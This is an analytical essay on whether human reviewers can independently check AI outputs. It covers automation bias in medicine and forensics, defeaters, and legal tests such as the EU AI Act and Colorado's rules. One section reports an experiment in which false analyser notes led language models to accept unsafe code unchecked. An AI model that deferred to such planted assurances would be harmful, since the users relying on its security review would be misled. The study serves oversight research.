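Chance could explain part of the conflict between the meal and heart-sound experiments, but there are also good reasons to expect different results. The simulated meal AI made its mistakes by failing to recognise an ingredient, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. The heart-sound system gave only "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who had heard a murmur could replay the recording, but the recommendation didn't show her where the system had gone wrong.

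The doctors also had a misleading reason to defer. If a doctor believed that the system was right 96% of the time and that she was right 80% of the time, and assumed that their errors were unrelated, she should have expected to be right in only about one disagreement in seven. Deferring was sensible given what the researchers had told her. Judging first made each disagreement explicit, which gave her more apparent evidence against her own judgment. A doctor who sees the recommendation before listening may never form a separate opinion.

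Both experiments found that people who received wrong advice after a forced pause still did worse than people who received no advice. All three judge-first tests let the person who made the first judgement abandon it alone, whereas the full procedure would send a disagreement to someone else. In the last block of the heart-sound study, every correct first answer contradicted the AI, so all of them would have gone to arbitration instead of depending on the doctor's confidence. A department would also have seen the rate of disagreement rise sharply from block to block, which is a good reason to look for a fault even if no single doctor notices one. The study is therefore a strong argument against letting reviewers quietly revise their answers, but a weaker one against recording those answers first.

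### Fingerprint candidate lists

Fingerprint examiners can't judge the whole case before seeing the output. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software searches a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. An examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger.

In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror, Kasey Wertheim and colleagues tested whether the order in which a computer ranks possible fingerprint matches affects examiners' decisions. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal casework. Each list contained 15 prints, and the researchers varied the position of the matching print. This affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners also made more false identifications near the top of the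 list, sometimes when the correct print was further down.

An examiner who looks hardest at the top candidates is partly relying on the software's ranking when she confirms the top-ranked print, though this habit is reasonable if the software usually ranks the right print first. A laboratory can hide the ranking by shuffling the list and removing the similarity scores. This makes her judgement more independent, but it doesn't give her independent evidence, because the software still selected all 15 prints for their resemblance to the mark. Even the wrong prints may therefore look convincing.

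After the 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, an FBI search for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators returned 20 candidates. An examiner matched it to the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners agreed, but Spanish police later matched the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general found in 2006 that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that examiners had reinterpreted some features of the crime-scene print after seeing Mayfield's.

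*Sequential unmasking* addresses this kind of reinterpretation. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for DNA evidence, so that an analyst would interpret the crime-scene sample before learning the suspect's profile. For fingerprints, the examiner records the features she can see in the crime-scene print, such as places where a ridge ends or forks, before she looks at the candidates. Dror and colleagues proposed a stricter version in 2015, *linear sequential unmasking*, which lets examiners return to the original print but restricts how they can change the features they recorded and requires them to document each change.

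The procedure protects the examiner's early judgement about what the crime-scene print contains, since she can't decide whether two prints match until she has seen both. If she later reports a forked ridge that happens to match the leading candidate, her notes will show that she hadn't seen it before. The notes do less to stop her from hurrying through the bottom of the list. The laboratory needs a shuffled list, or a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion, to prevent that.

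### Double reading and the Swedish trial

Breast screening has long used independent double reading without any software. Two radiologists each record a verdict on a mammogram without knowing the other's, and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. A second reader raises the number of cancers found by roughly 6% to 15%.

The Swedish MASAI trial compared standard double reading with a system that removes much of this independence. In that system, radiologists saw the software's score from the start, and only women with a score of 10 got a second reader. The cancer detection and workload figures in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other figures come from the final results that Gommers and colleagues published in 2026.

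| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Of those, invasive cancers (number) | 89 | 75 |
| Screen-reading workload | | 44.2% lower |

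The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers found between screenings. This rate is particularly useful for judging a human check because it counts cancers that the whole screening process missed, whether or not the software had flagged them. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported system may therefore have reduced these cancers by about a third or increased them by almost a fifth, but the result met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse.

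These results seriously challenge the view that reviewers must always judge first. Radiologists who knew the software's score found more cancers than pairs of radiologists who had no software, with 44% less reading work. This may be partly because the software shared fewer mistakes with a radiologist than a second radiologist would have.

But MASAI compared reading with software to reading without it. It had no group in which radiologists judged first and then saw the same software's score, so it can't show that seeing the score early was better. A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD came closer to measuring what independent human reading adds. As Lehnen and colleagues explain, its radiologists didn't see the AI's results while reading, and examinations with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus the AI found about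 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI without a first radiologist found about 2% fewer. The radiologist's separate reading therefore added about 6% to the cancers found, although the confidence intervals around the two figures overlap.

The MASAI design also relies heavily on one radiologist when the software is wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* evaluates MASAI's version of the software on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of those that appeared between screenings. Under the trial's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the remaining cancers, and would have seen a lower score before looking at the image. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening but did no better on those that appeared between screenings.

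An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. Experience may matter most for the cancers with low scores. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists made the most mistakes when they saw wrong suggestions.

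### What judging first costs

A judge-first procedure saves no human reading, because someone must examine every case as if the software didn't exist. In the example of 1,000 cases, people make 1,260 judgements, including arbitration. A clinic that bought software because it has too few radiologists may not have enough staff for this, in which case women wait longer for their results.

Arbitration can take a lot of time even when the software finds cancers that people miss. In the German study where software served as a third reader, it added 861 cases to the consensus meeting's list and found ten more cancers, so the radiologists discussed about 86 extra cases for each extra cancer. Answering before seeing the output may add less time per case. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, a difference that could be due to chance.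 When the researchers left out six participants who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, on cases that took the other group about ten and a half minutes.

First judgements can also become careless. A radiologist who knows she can change her answer after seeing the software's score has little reason to search carefully beforehand. In breast screening, she could type "normal" every time and be right for more than 99% of women, so the hospital couldn't tell from her accuracy or her rate of agreement with the software that she wasn't searching. It would have to look at how long she spends on each image, or how many known cancers she finds before the score appears. Sending disagreements between her first answer and the software to arbitration gives her a better reason to take that answer seriously.

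Doctors may sincerely believe they are judging independently. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, several described working out their own diagnosis before consulting a language model. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Participants in the heart-sound study might have said the same, since most didn't notice that the system had begun to mislead them.

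People can also defend a first judgement because they have committed themselves to it, though the evidence for this is less direct. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a study of 227 radiologists. An AI model was more accurate than most of them, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its advice too little weight. The study wasn't about the order of judgements, so it doesn't show that recording an answer makes people stubborn. But a radiologist who already undervalues the software would have one more reason to dismiss it after recording her own answer.

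Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran that study, suggests letting the AI read the cases where it is confident, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. This would save work and avoid pointless arguments with confident doctors. But no human would check the AI's most confident mistakes, and a confident doctor would never learn that the software's reading differed from hers.

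A hospital that can't have radiologists judge every case before seeing the software's score could have them do so for a random tenth of cases. The software would save time on the rest, and the sample would show how accurate the radiologists are unaided and how often the score changes their minds. Reading the sampled cases would also give them regular practice at working without help. For women outside the sample, the radiologist would still see the score first.

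## Evidence that a particular output is wrong

A radiologist who sees the software's score before she reads the mammogram can still catch a mistake if she has information that counts against the score. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, argue that designers should deliberately supply such information to users who find it difficult to verify an output independently. Teaching these users how the system works wouldn't be enough. Someone could fully understand a program that chose between two answers by flipping a coin and still not know whether its answer was right.

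These users need a *defeater*, which is information that removes the justification for believing an output.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp explain that the ship's identification system first classified the airliner correctly as civilian. It then returned "military" because an operator had forgotten to reset its range and it had picked up a different aircraft at an Iranian base.

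The crew's timetable of commercial flights was a *rebutting* defeater because it was independent evidence that the aircraft was civilian. A message that nobody had reset the range would have been an *undercutting* defeater, because it would have shown that the label "military" was unreliable without showing what the aircraft was.

Evidence that an output is wrong is useful only if it reaches the reviewer in time and in a usable form. Checking the timetable didn't save the airliner, because the region's four time zones confused the operator and the ship's sharp turns sent papers flying. Another screen showed that the aircraft was climbing, while an attacker would have been descending, but it was far from the screen the crew was watching.

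In 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. He concluded within about five minutes that the alarm was false, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and partly because he distrusted the system. Only the first reason was evidence against an attack, since distrusting the system just made its alarm weaker evidence of one. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

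Probability makes the difference between the two kinds clearer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use definitions by the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, who measures how strongly an output supports a claim as

support = log(*P*(output if the claim is true) / *P*(output if the claim is false))

An undercutting defeater reduces the support that an output gives to a claim. A rebutting defeater makes the claim less likely whether or not there is any output.

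Suppose that 2% of applications for a benefit are fraudulent, and that software flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the honest ones. A flagged application then has a 27% chance of being fraudulent. If an official learns that the software flags half of all honest applicants with two nationalities, the chance for such an applicant falls to 3.5%, because the flag is now weak evidence of fraud. The chance also falls to 3.5% if she instead receives a letter that honest applicants are ten times as likely as fraudulent ones to be able to produce, but then her new evidence is about the applicant rather than the software.

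An undercutting defeater can at most make the flag worthless, which returns the official's estimate to the 2% she would have assumed for anyone. Rebutting evidence can lower her estimate well below 2%. After an undercutting defeater, the reviewer therefore still has to answer the question by other means. This is a much smaller problem for a radiologist, who has the mammogram, than for an official who has only the flag.

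### Acting on a false output

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also appeal to the *norm of practical reasoning*, a rule about which claims people may rely on when they decide what to do. In a popular version, people may rely on a claim only if they know it. Nobody can know something false, so an official who acts on a wrong output breaks the norm. She may not deserve blame, since a person also breaks it by going to the fridge for milk without knowing that a thief has taken it.

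A rival version of the norm requires only justified belief. An official who follows a wrong output from a trustworthy system meets it, as a reliabilist would accept. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reply that a defeater would remove or weaken her justification, so even on this version she may not ignore one. They are right, but only about defeaters she has. An organisation could keep its officials justified by telling them nothing, and the Dutch tax agency came close to doing so.

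### The Dutch tax agency

In 2013 the agency began using an algorithm that gave benefit applications a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. An official made the final decision on whether to treat an applicant as a suspect, but managers had deliberately given officials as little information as possible. Officials saw only whether the software rated the application as suspicious, without any reasons, and had no other source to compare the rating with.

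The software wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. An official who chose to investigate could open the full file, which could have cleared them. But reading the file took a long time, and the flag often made staff so critical of applicants that small errors in a form could lead to penalties. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that the agency's use of dual nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

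The table lists Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main suggestions for what the agency could have shown its officials instead. The last column, which is not theirs, shows where each piece of information would come from.

| Information | What it counts against | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The software is unsure, or gave weight to irrelevant features | The software's reliability here | The software |
| The application is unlike those the software learned from | The software's reliability here | The training data |
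| Fraudsters have changed their methods | The software's reliability here | Agency staff |
| Changing only the applicant's nationality changes the result | The software's reliability here | A second run of the software |
| The applicant has lived at the stated address and paid tax for years | The accusation | Other official records |
| The childcare provider confirms the arrangement | The accusation | The provider |

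Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count the nationality test as a rebutting defeater, but it better fits their own definition of an undercutting one. The test shows that the applicant's nationality produced the flag, which is a strong reason to ignore the flag, but it doesn't show that the applicant is honest.

Several of these defeaters depend on the system they are supposed to check. For example, if the software is wrong but estimates its uncertainty as low, no warning will appear. The provider's letter is much more independent, because the provider knows whether the child attends without relying on the software.

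The address record is harder to classify. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that its value depends on whether the software has already used it. If the software has taken the genuine address into account and still found strong signs of fraud, an official who clears everyone with a genuine address will let fraudsters through. If the software never had the record, the official has new evidence. An official therefore needs to know the system's inputs to tell whether the record is an independent check or adds almost nothing.

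Independent evidence can also go out of date at the same time as the software. The original frauds involved people registered at false Dutch addresses. Once criminals stopped doing this, a genuine address would have been weaker evidence of honesty, and software trained on the old cases would have relied on the wrong signs. An official who checked the software's output against the address might have found that they agreed, because both were wrong in assuming the old pattern of fraud.

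Designers can build warnings only for errors they expect. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp name five sources of error: ordinary inaccuracy, changed conditions, missing information, bias, and spurious correlations. Their only tool for the last is to consult the scientific literature before building the system. A program meant to identify criminals by their faces could report high confidence and receive only faces like those in its training data, so none of the other warnings would go off.

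Jovchevski and colleagues mention that it might help to tell users when the system has found no defeater. This could be risky, because an official who sees "no problems found" beside a flag may treat it as a second opinion in favour of the flag, when it means only that none of the anticipated problems occurred. Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that if there are too many defeaters, people may start to ignore them or treat them as a formality. Somebody has to choose how strong a defeater must be before the reviewer sees it, and the reviewer depends on that choice.

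### Reflection machines

A *reflection machine* asks the reviewer questions instead of giving her information. Pim Haselager and colleagues developed the idea for medical decision support. After a doctor sees a recommendation, the machine might ask why the software made it, what the software may have overlooked about this patient, or whether another interpretation is possible. Like cognitive forcing, it is meant to make the doctor think again before she acts, but its questions can respond to the case and to her answers.

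Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that doctors might come to depend on the reflection machine as they did on the original software. They reply that the risk is smaller because the machine produces questions, which only need to be relevant, rather than factual claims that could be right or wrong.

This reply works for general questions such as "How sure are you?" but less well for the more useful ones. Jovchevski and colleagues say that a machine may point out inconsistent data or an unusual patient profile, and either of these can be a mistake. A question also directs attention. If the machine asks a radiologist about a shadow in the left breast, she may search the right one less carefully. If it asks nothing, she may conclude that there was nothing to ask about.

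A second objection is that doctors would soon click through the questions. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this happens with any routine, including checklists, and recommend unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the doctor wrote. They also accept that a reflection machine is no use to someone who has only seconds to decide.

There is little evidence so far that the questions help people catch errors. Participants who used a reflection machine in a simulation of police stop-and-frisk decisions generally liked it, and found questions about their own certainty the most relevant. Their approval doesn't show that they made better decisions. Questions can help a reviewer who has contrary evidence but hasn't thought about it, as in weak automation bias. They offer less to the doctor with the heart attack prediction, because more reflection wouldn't provide anything to compare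 it with.

### When explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people spot faulty outputs, as many designers hope. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which explanations didn't consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to do so. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of rapid triage decisions, found that physicians gave a system's advice about the same weight with an explanation as without one. Some physicians questioned details of the explanation, so they seem to have read it.

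An explanation's value may depend on how much work it saves. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but anyone can easily check whether a drawn route crosses a wall. A radiologist can likewise check a mark on a mammogram easily, but an explanation of an all-clear saves her no work because she still has to search the whole image.

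*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of output from the language model GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no help. The others saw one of the three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought.

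| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The figures for the list are based on its top-ranked diagnosis. The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was right, and cases where both were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points).

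Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes, but their figures give this limited support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, those who saw the reasoning followed it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. Radiologists checking the reasoning should have hesitated more when it was faulty, although they may have recognised the right diagnosis from the image.

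Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also made it more accurate. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but the format also had the least opportunity to matter in those cases. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

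The result for the ranked list is more surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. This is plausible, but the percentages for wrong diagnoses are based on very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the diagnosis alone and four with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the difference between the formats may be due to which cases it got wrong.

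### Outputs that can be tested apart from their source

Some outputs can be checked without knowing anything about the system that produced them. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A fairly small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it.

When a language model writes a proof only in ordinary mathematical prose, a mathematician has to follow the argument herself, and even a specialist may find a long, fluent proof hard to check.

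The mathematician still has to check that the statement written in Lean is the theorem she has in mind, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. A definition might leave out an important case, for instance, and make the theorem much easier to prove. She now depends on the checking program and on whoever translated the theorem, rather than on the model's reasoning. This is usually an improvement, because a few definitions take much less time to read than a long proof, and the checking program has no tendency to make the same mistakes as the model.

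Research results are harder to test in this way. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI system a question whose answer some of its scientists have found but not yet published, and asks those scientists to judge the system's attempt.

A computer can test whether code runs, but working code may still fail to answer the research question. Scientists who have worked on the same question themselves can judge this because they have independent evidence, though they might undervalue an approach that differs from their own. A laboratory usually gives a question to an AI system because nobody has answered it, so it rarely has a reviewer who already knows what a good answer looks like.

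Most of the outputs discussed earlier are harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a research result. A hospital can test a cancer diagnosis with a biopsy, which doesn't depend on the software that read the image, but it can't biopsy every woman who gets an all-clear. It can test the prediction of a heart attack only by waiting to see whether one occurs, and by then the reviewer's approval has taken effect.

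### Help from the same system

A reviewer with no such test might use AI to help her examine the output. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this kind of help. In the first, 192 people recruited online were each given four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered on their own, then questioned a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time, and could then revise their answers.

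The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying those answers. Half of the participants had first read arguments by the same model for *both* answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants did better on the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading the argument for the other answer may have worked a little like a rebutting defeater, even though the model under review wrote it.

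The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the chatbot's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer in the conversation. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. A reviewer can use contradictions as undercutting evidence without knowing the subject. However, this method fails when a system is consistently wrong, and better systems will probably contradict themselves less.

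An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses its data. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The researchers who did the reanalysis suggest that people may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. If so, the benefit came from their own knowledge and not from skill at examining the chatbot's answers, and it will shrink as chatbots become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

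Reviewers had better conditions in the second study, in which 106 paid freelancers each judged 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

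The freelancers could search the whole internet for independent evidence. But after their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. The researchers think people who found support for any part of the answer came to trust its conclusion. An answer usually contains many true statements, so a reviewer who confirms several of them can easily miss the false one on which the conclusion depends.

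Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They got 73% right on average, about the same as those who saw one. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others did worse than almost everyone. The group was too small to show that people research better without AI. But if their mistakes fell on different questions from GPT-4's, comparing the two sets of answers would have exposed errors that the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer first had persuaded themselves to accept.

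### When the second system defers to the first

Using a different system as the aid should reduce this problem, but the second system may defer to the first. Programmers look for security holes with *static analysers*, which examine code without running it. Some then give the analyser's notes to a language model and ask it to judge the code. Liu and Gao tested how language models respond to false notes.

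The experiment used pairs of functions (short pieces of code), one with a security hole and the other with the hole repaired. Some of the faulty versions came with a false assurance that the missing safety check was present, and some of the repaired versions came with a false alarm that the check was missing. The experiment tested 11 configurations of models from four companies.

False assurances reduced the share of security holes that models found by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. Liu and Gao explain that a model given a false alarm looks for the supposedly missing check and finds it, whereas a model given a false assurance tends to repeat it and move on. This pattern was common, but one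 model that labelled most code as faulty was hardly affected by either kind of note.

When Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms (76% versus 79%). It had the contrary evidence and could use it, but usually didn't check it without that instruction, which is close to weak automation bias in people. The British screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked may have made a similar mistake.

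Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims that needed verifying did not reliably improve its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 64% to 82% on one set of faulty functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate step and then giving the model a list of the refuted ones worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

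A programmer who relied on these checked notes would depend less on the analyser but more on the model that checked them. In the trial where deepseek-chat checked claims separately, it confirmed 10% of the false assurances and rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings. The false assurances it confirmed would be more convincing because a second system had approved them. To find them, she would have to open the code at the line in question and look for the safety check herself.

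## Legal tests of genuine human review

Several laws now require a person to review certain automated decisions, or let people request such a review. A court or regulator then has to determine, often months later, whether the reviewer examined the case or only approved the output. Nobody can observe the reviewer's reasoning by then, so the evidence is usually the reviewer's training, powers and available information, and the employer's records. This evidence shows some kinds of independence much better than others.

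### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

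These provisions protect a reviewer's power to disagree more than they protect any of the three kinds of independence. A radiologist could see the software's score before the mammogram, have no information that the software lacked, and still meet all the provisions. Awareness of automation bias may not help her much. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

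Laux, writing while legislators were still negotiating the Act, found that the draft required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text has much the same weakness. He also reports that the European Parliament wanted to stop overseers from intervening where this would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. The final Act has no such exception, which is understandable because a reviewer can't know beforehand whether a particular override will do harm. But without the exception, the Act protects a reviewer's power to override even a system so accurate that most of her overrides would be mistakes.

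Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on security cameras with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate verifications may be enough.

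Separate verification stops the two people from influencing each other, but the software can still influence both. Both know it has proposed a match, and both compare the same two faces, which it selected because they look alike. Fingerprint examiners have the same problem with candidate lists, and several FBI examiners agreed on the false match to Brandon Mayfield. If each verifier would accept a false match 20% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would accept it 12% of the time, so a second verifier is worth having but would still miss most of the false matches the first accepts.

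None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

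Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

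Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. As Laux notes, software that recommends which students to admit falls outside Article 22 if an employee makes the final decision. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2017 with guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

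In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

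The Court worried that applicants would otherwise have no protection, since the bank usually couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything. The ruling means that a loan officer's signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In effect, it protects independent judgement, because it concerns how far the score determined the lender's decision. But the Court didn't define "draws strongly". A bank that nearly always agrees with the score may be copying it, or its staff may be studying each applicant's finances and reaching the same answer because the score is accurate.

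Dutch courts considered whether human review was genuine in a case about Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team examined the software's fraud signals, and that at least two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and the court also gave weight to the lack of any personal conversation with the drivers.

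The conversation matters because it could have given the employees independent evidence. A driver might have had an innocent explanation, unavailable to the software, for an odd route. Two employees who look at the same fraud signal can easily agree when neither has evidence that could contradict it.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found that software had deactivated drivers without meaningful human involvement, temporarily for suspected fraud and in some cases permanently for low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers about these automated decisions. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. The authority says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers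 can challenge them.

Hennis points out that it makes no difference under Article 22 whether an organisation builds its own software, as Uber did, or buys it, as most do. The duty falls on whoever decides about the person. A supplier can provide test results and technical documents about the tool, but these don't show whether anyone at the company looked at a particular driver's case.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

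European regulators have to show that a supposedly human decision was really automated. Colorado has adopted rules that shift much of this burden to the organisation. The rules implement *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. The law applies if an automated output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

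An organisation isn't automatically exempt just because it reviews every output. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with California's privacy regulations, which exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) suggests that an output will usually be more than a trivial factor in an employer's decision, because otherwise the employer would have no reason to use the tool.

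The state's Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. The rules presume material influence if a tool ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision. In one example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores while deciding.

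An employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of the hiring manager's review. That evidence should show that she independently analysed substantial information other than the automated output, and that she had the necessary time, authority and expertise. A decision that contradicts the output also counts in the employer's favour. The employer can't rebut the presumption if she hired the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else.

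A manager who never sees a score can still depend on the software if it selected the applications that reached her. She may judge 20 applications entirely on their merits, but she can't tell whether the software wrongly rejected another. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool can also have material influence by filtering or narrowing the information that the decision-maker considers. This part of the rules concerns whether the reviewer's evidence is independent of the tool.

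The Colorado Department of Law had considered two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under one, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the manager had recorded her judgement before she could see the output, or had never seen it. The other depended on whether she had analysed substantial information besides the output, and had the authority and knowledge to decide from that information. The adopted list, as Staney quotes it, closely follows the second standard and adds the requirement of time.

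So an employer mainly has to show that the manager had evidence independent of the software, and can succeed even if her judgement wasn't independent. Suppose she knows before an interview that the software scored a candidate 95 out of 100. Her notes will contain evidence that the software never had, but the score may have led her to mistake a vague answer for a thoughtful one. The rejected standard would have given her employer a clearer reason to hide the score until after the interview. Under the adopted rules, a dated record of her first judgement would presumably still help to rebut the presumption, but an employer can rebut it without one.

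Before the adoption, critics objected to presuming that a tool influenced a decision when the person and the tool reach the same answer. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at an October hearing wanted the test to depend on how much the decision-maker had relied on the tool. They were right that agreement proves little. But the employer decides what the manager sees and what records to keep, so it can show how the manager decided much more easily than a rejected applicant can.

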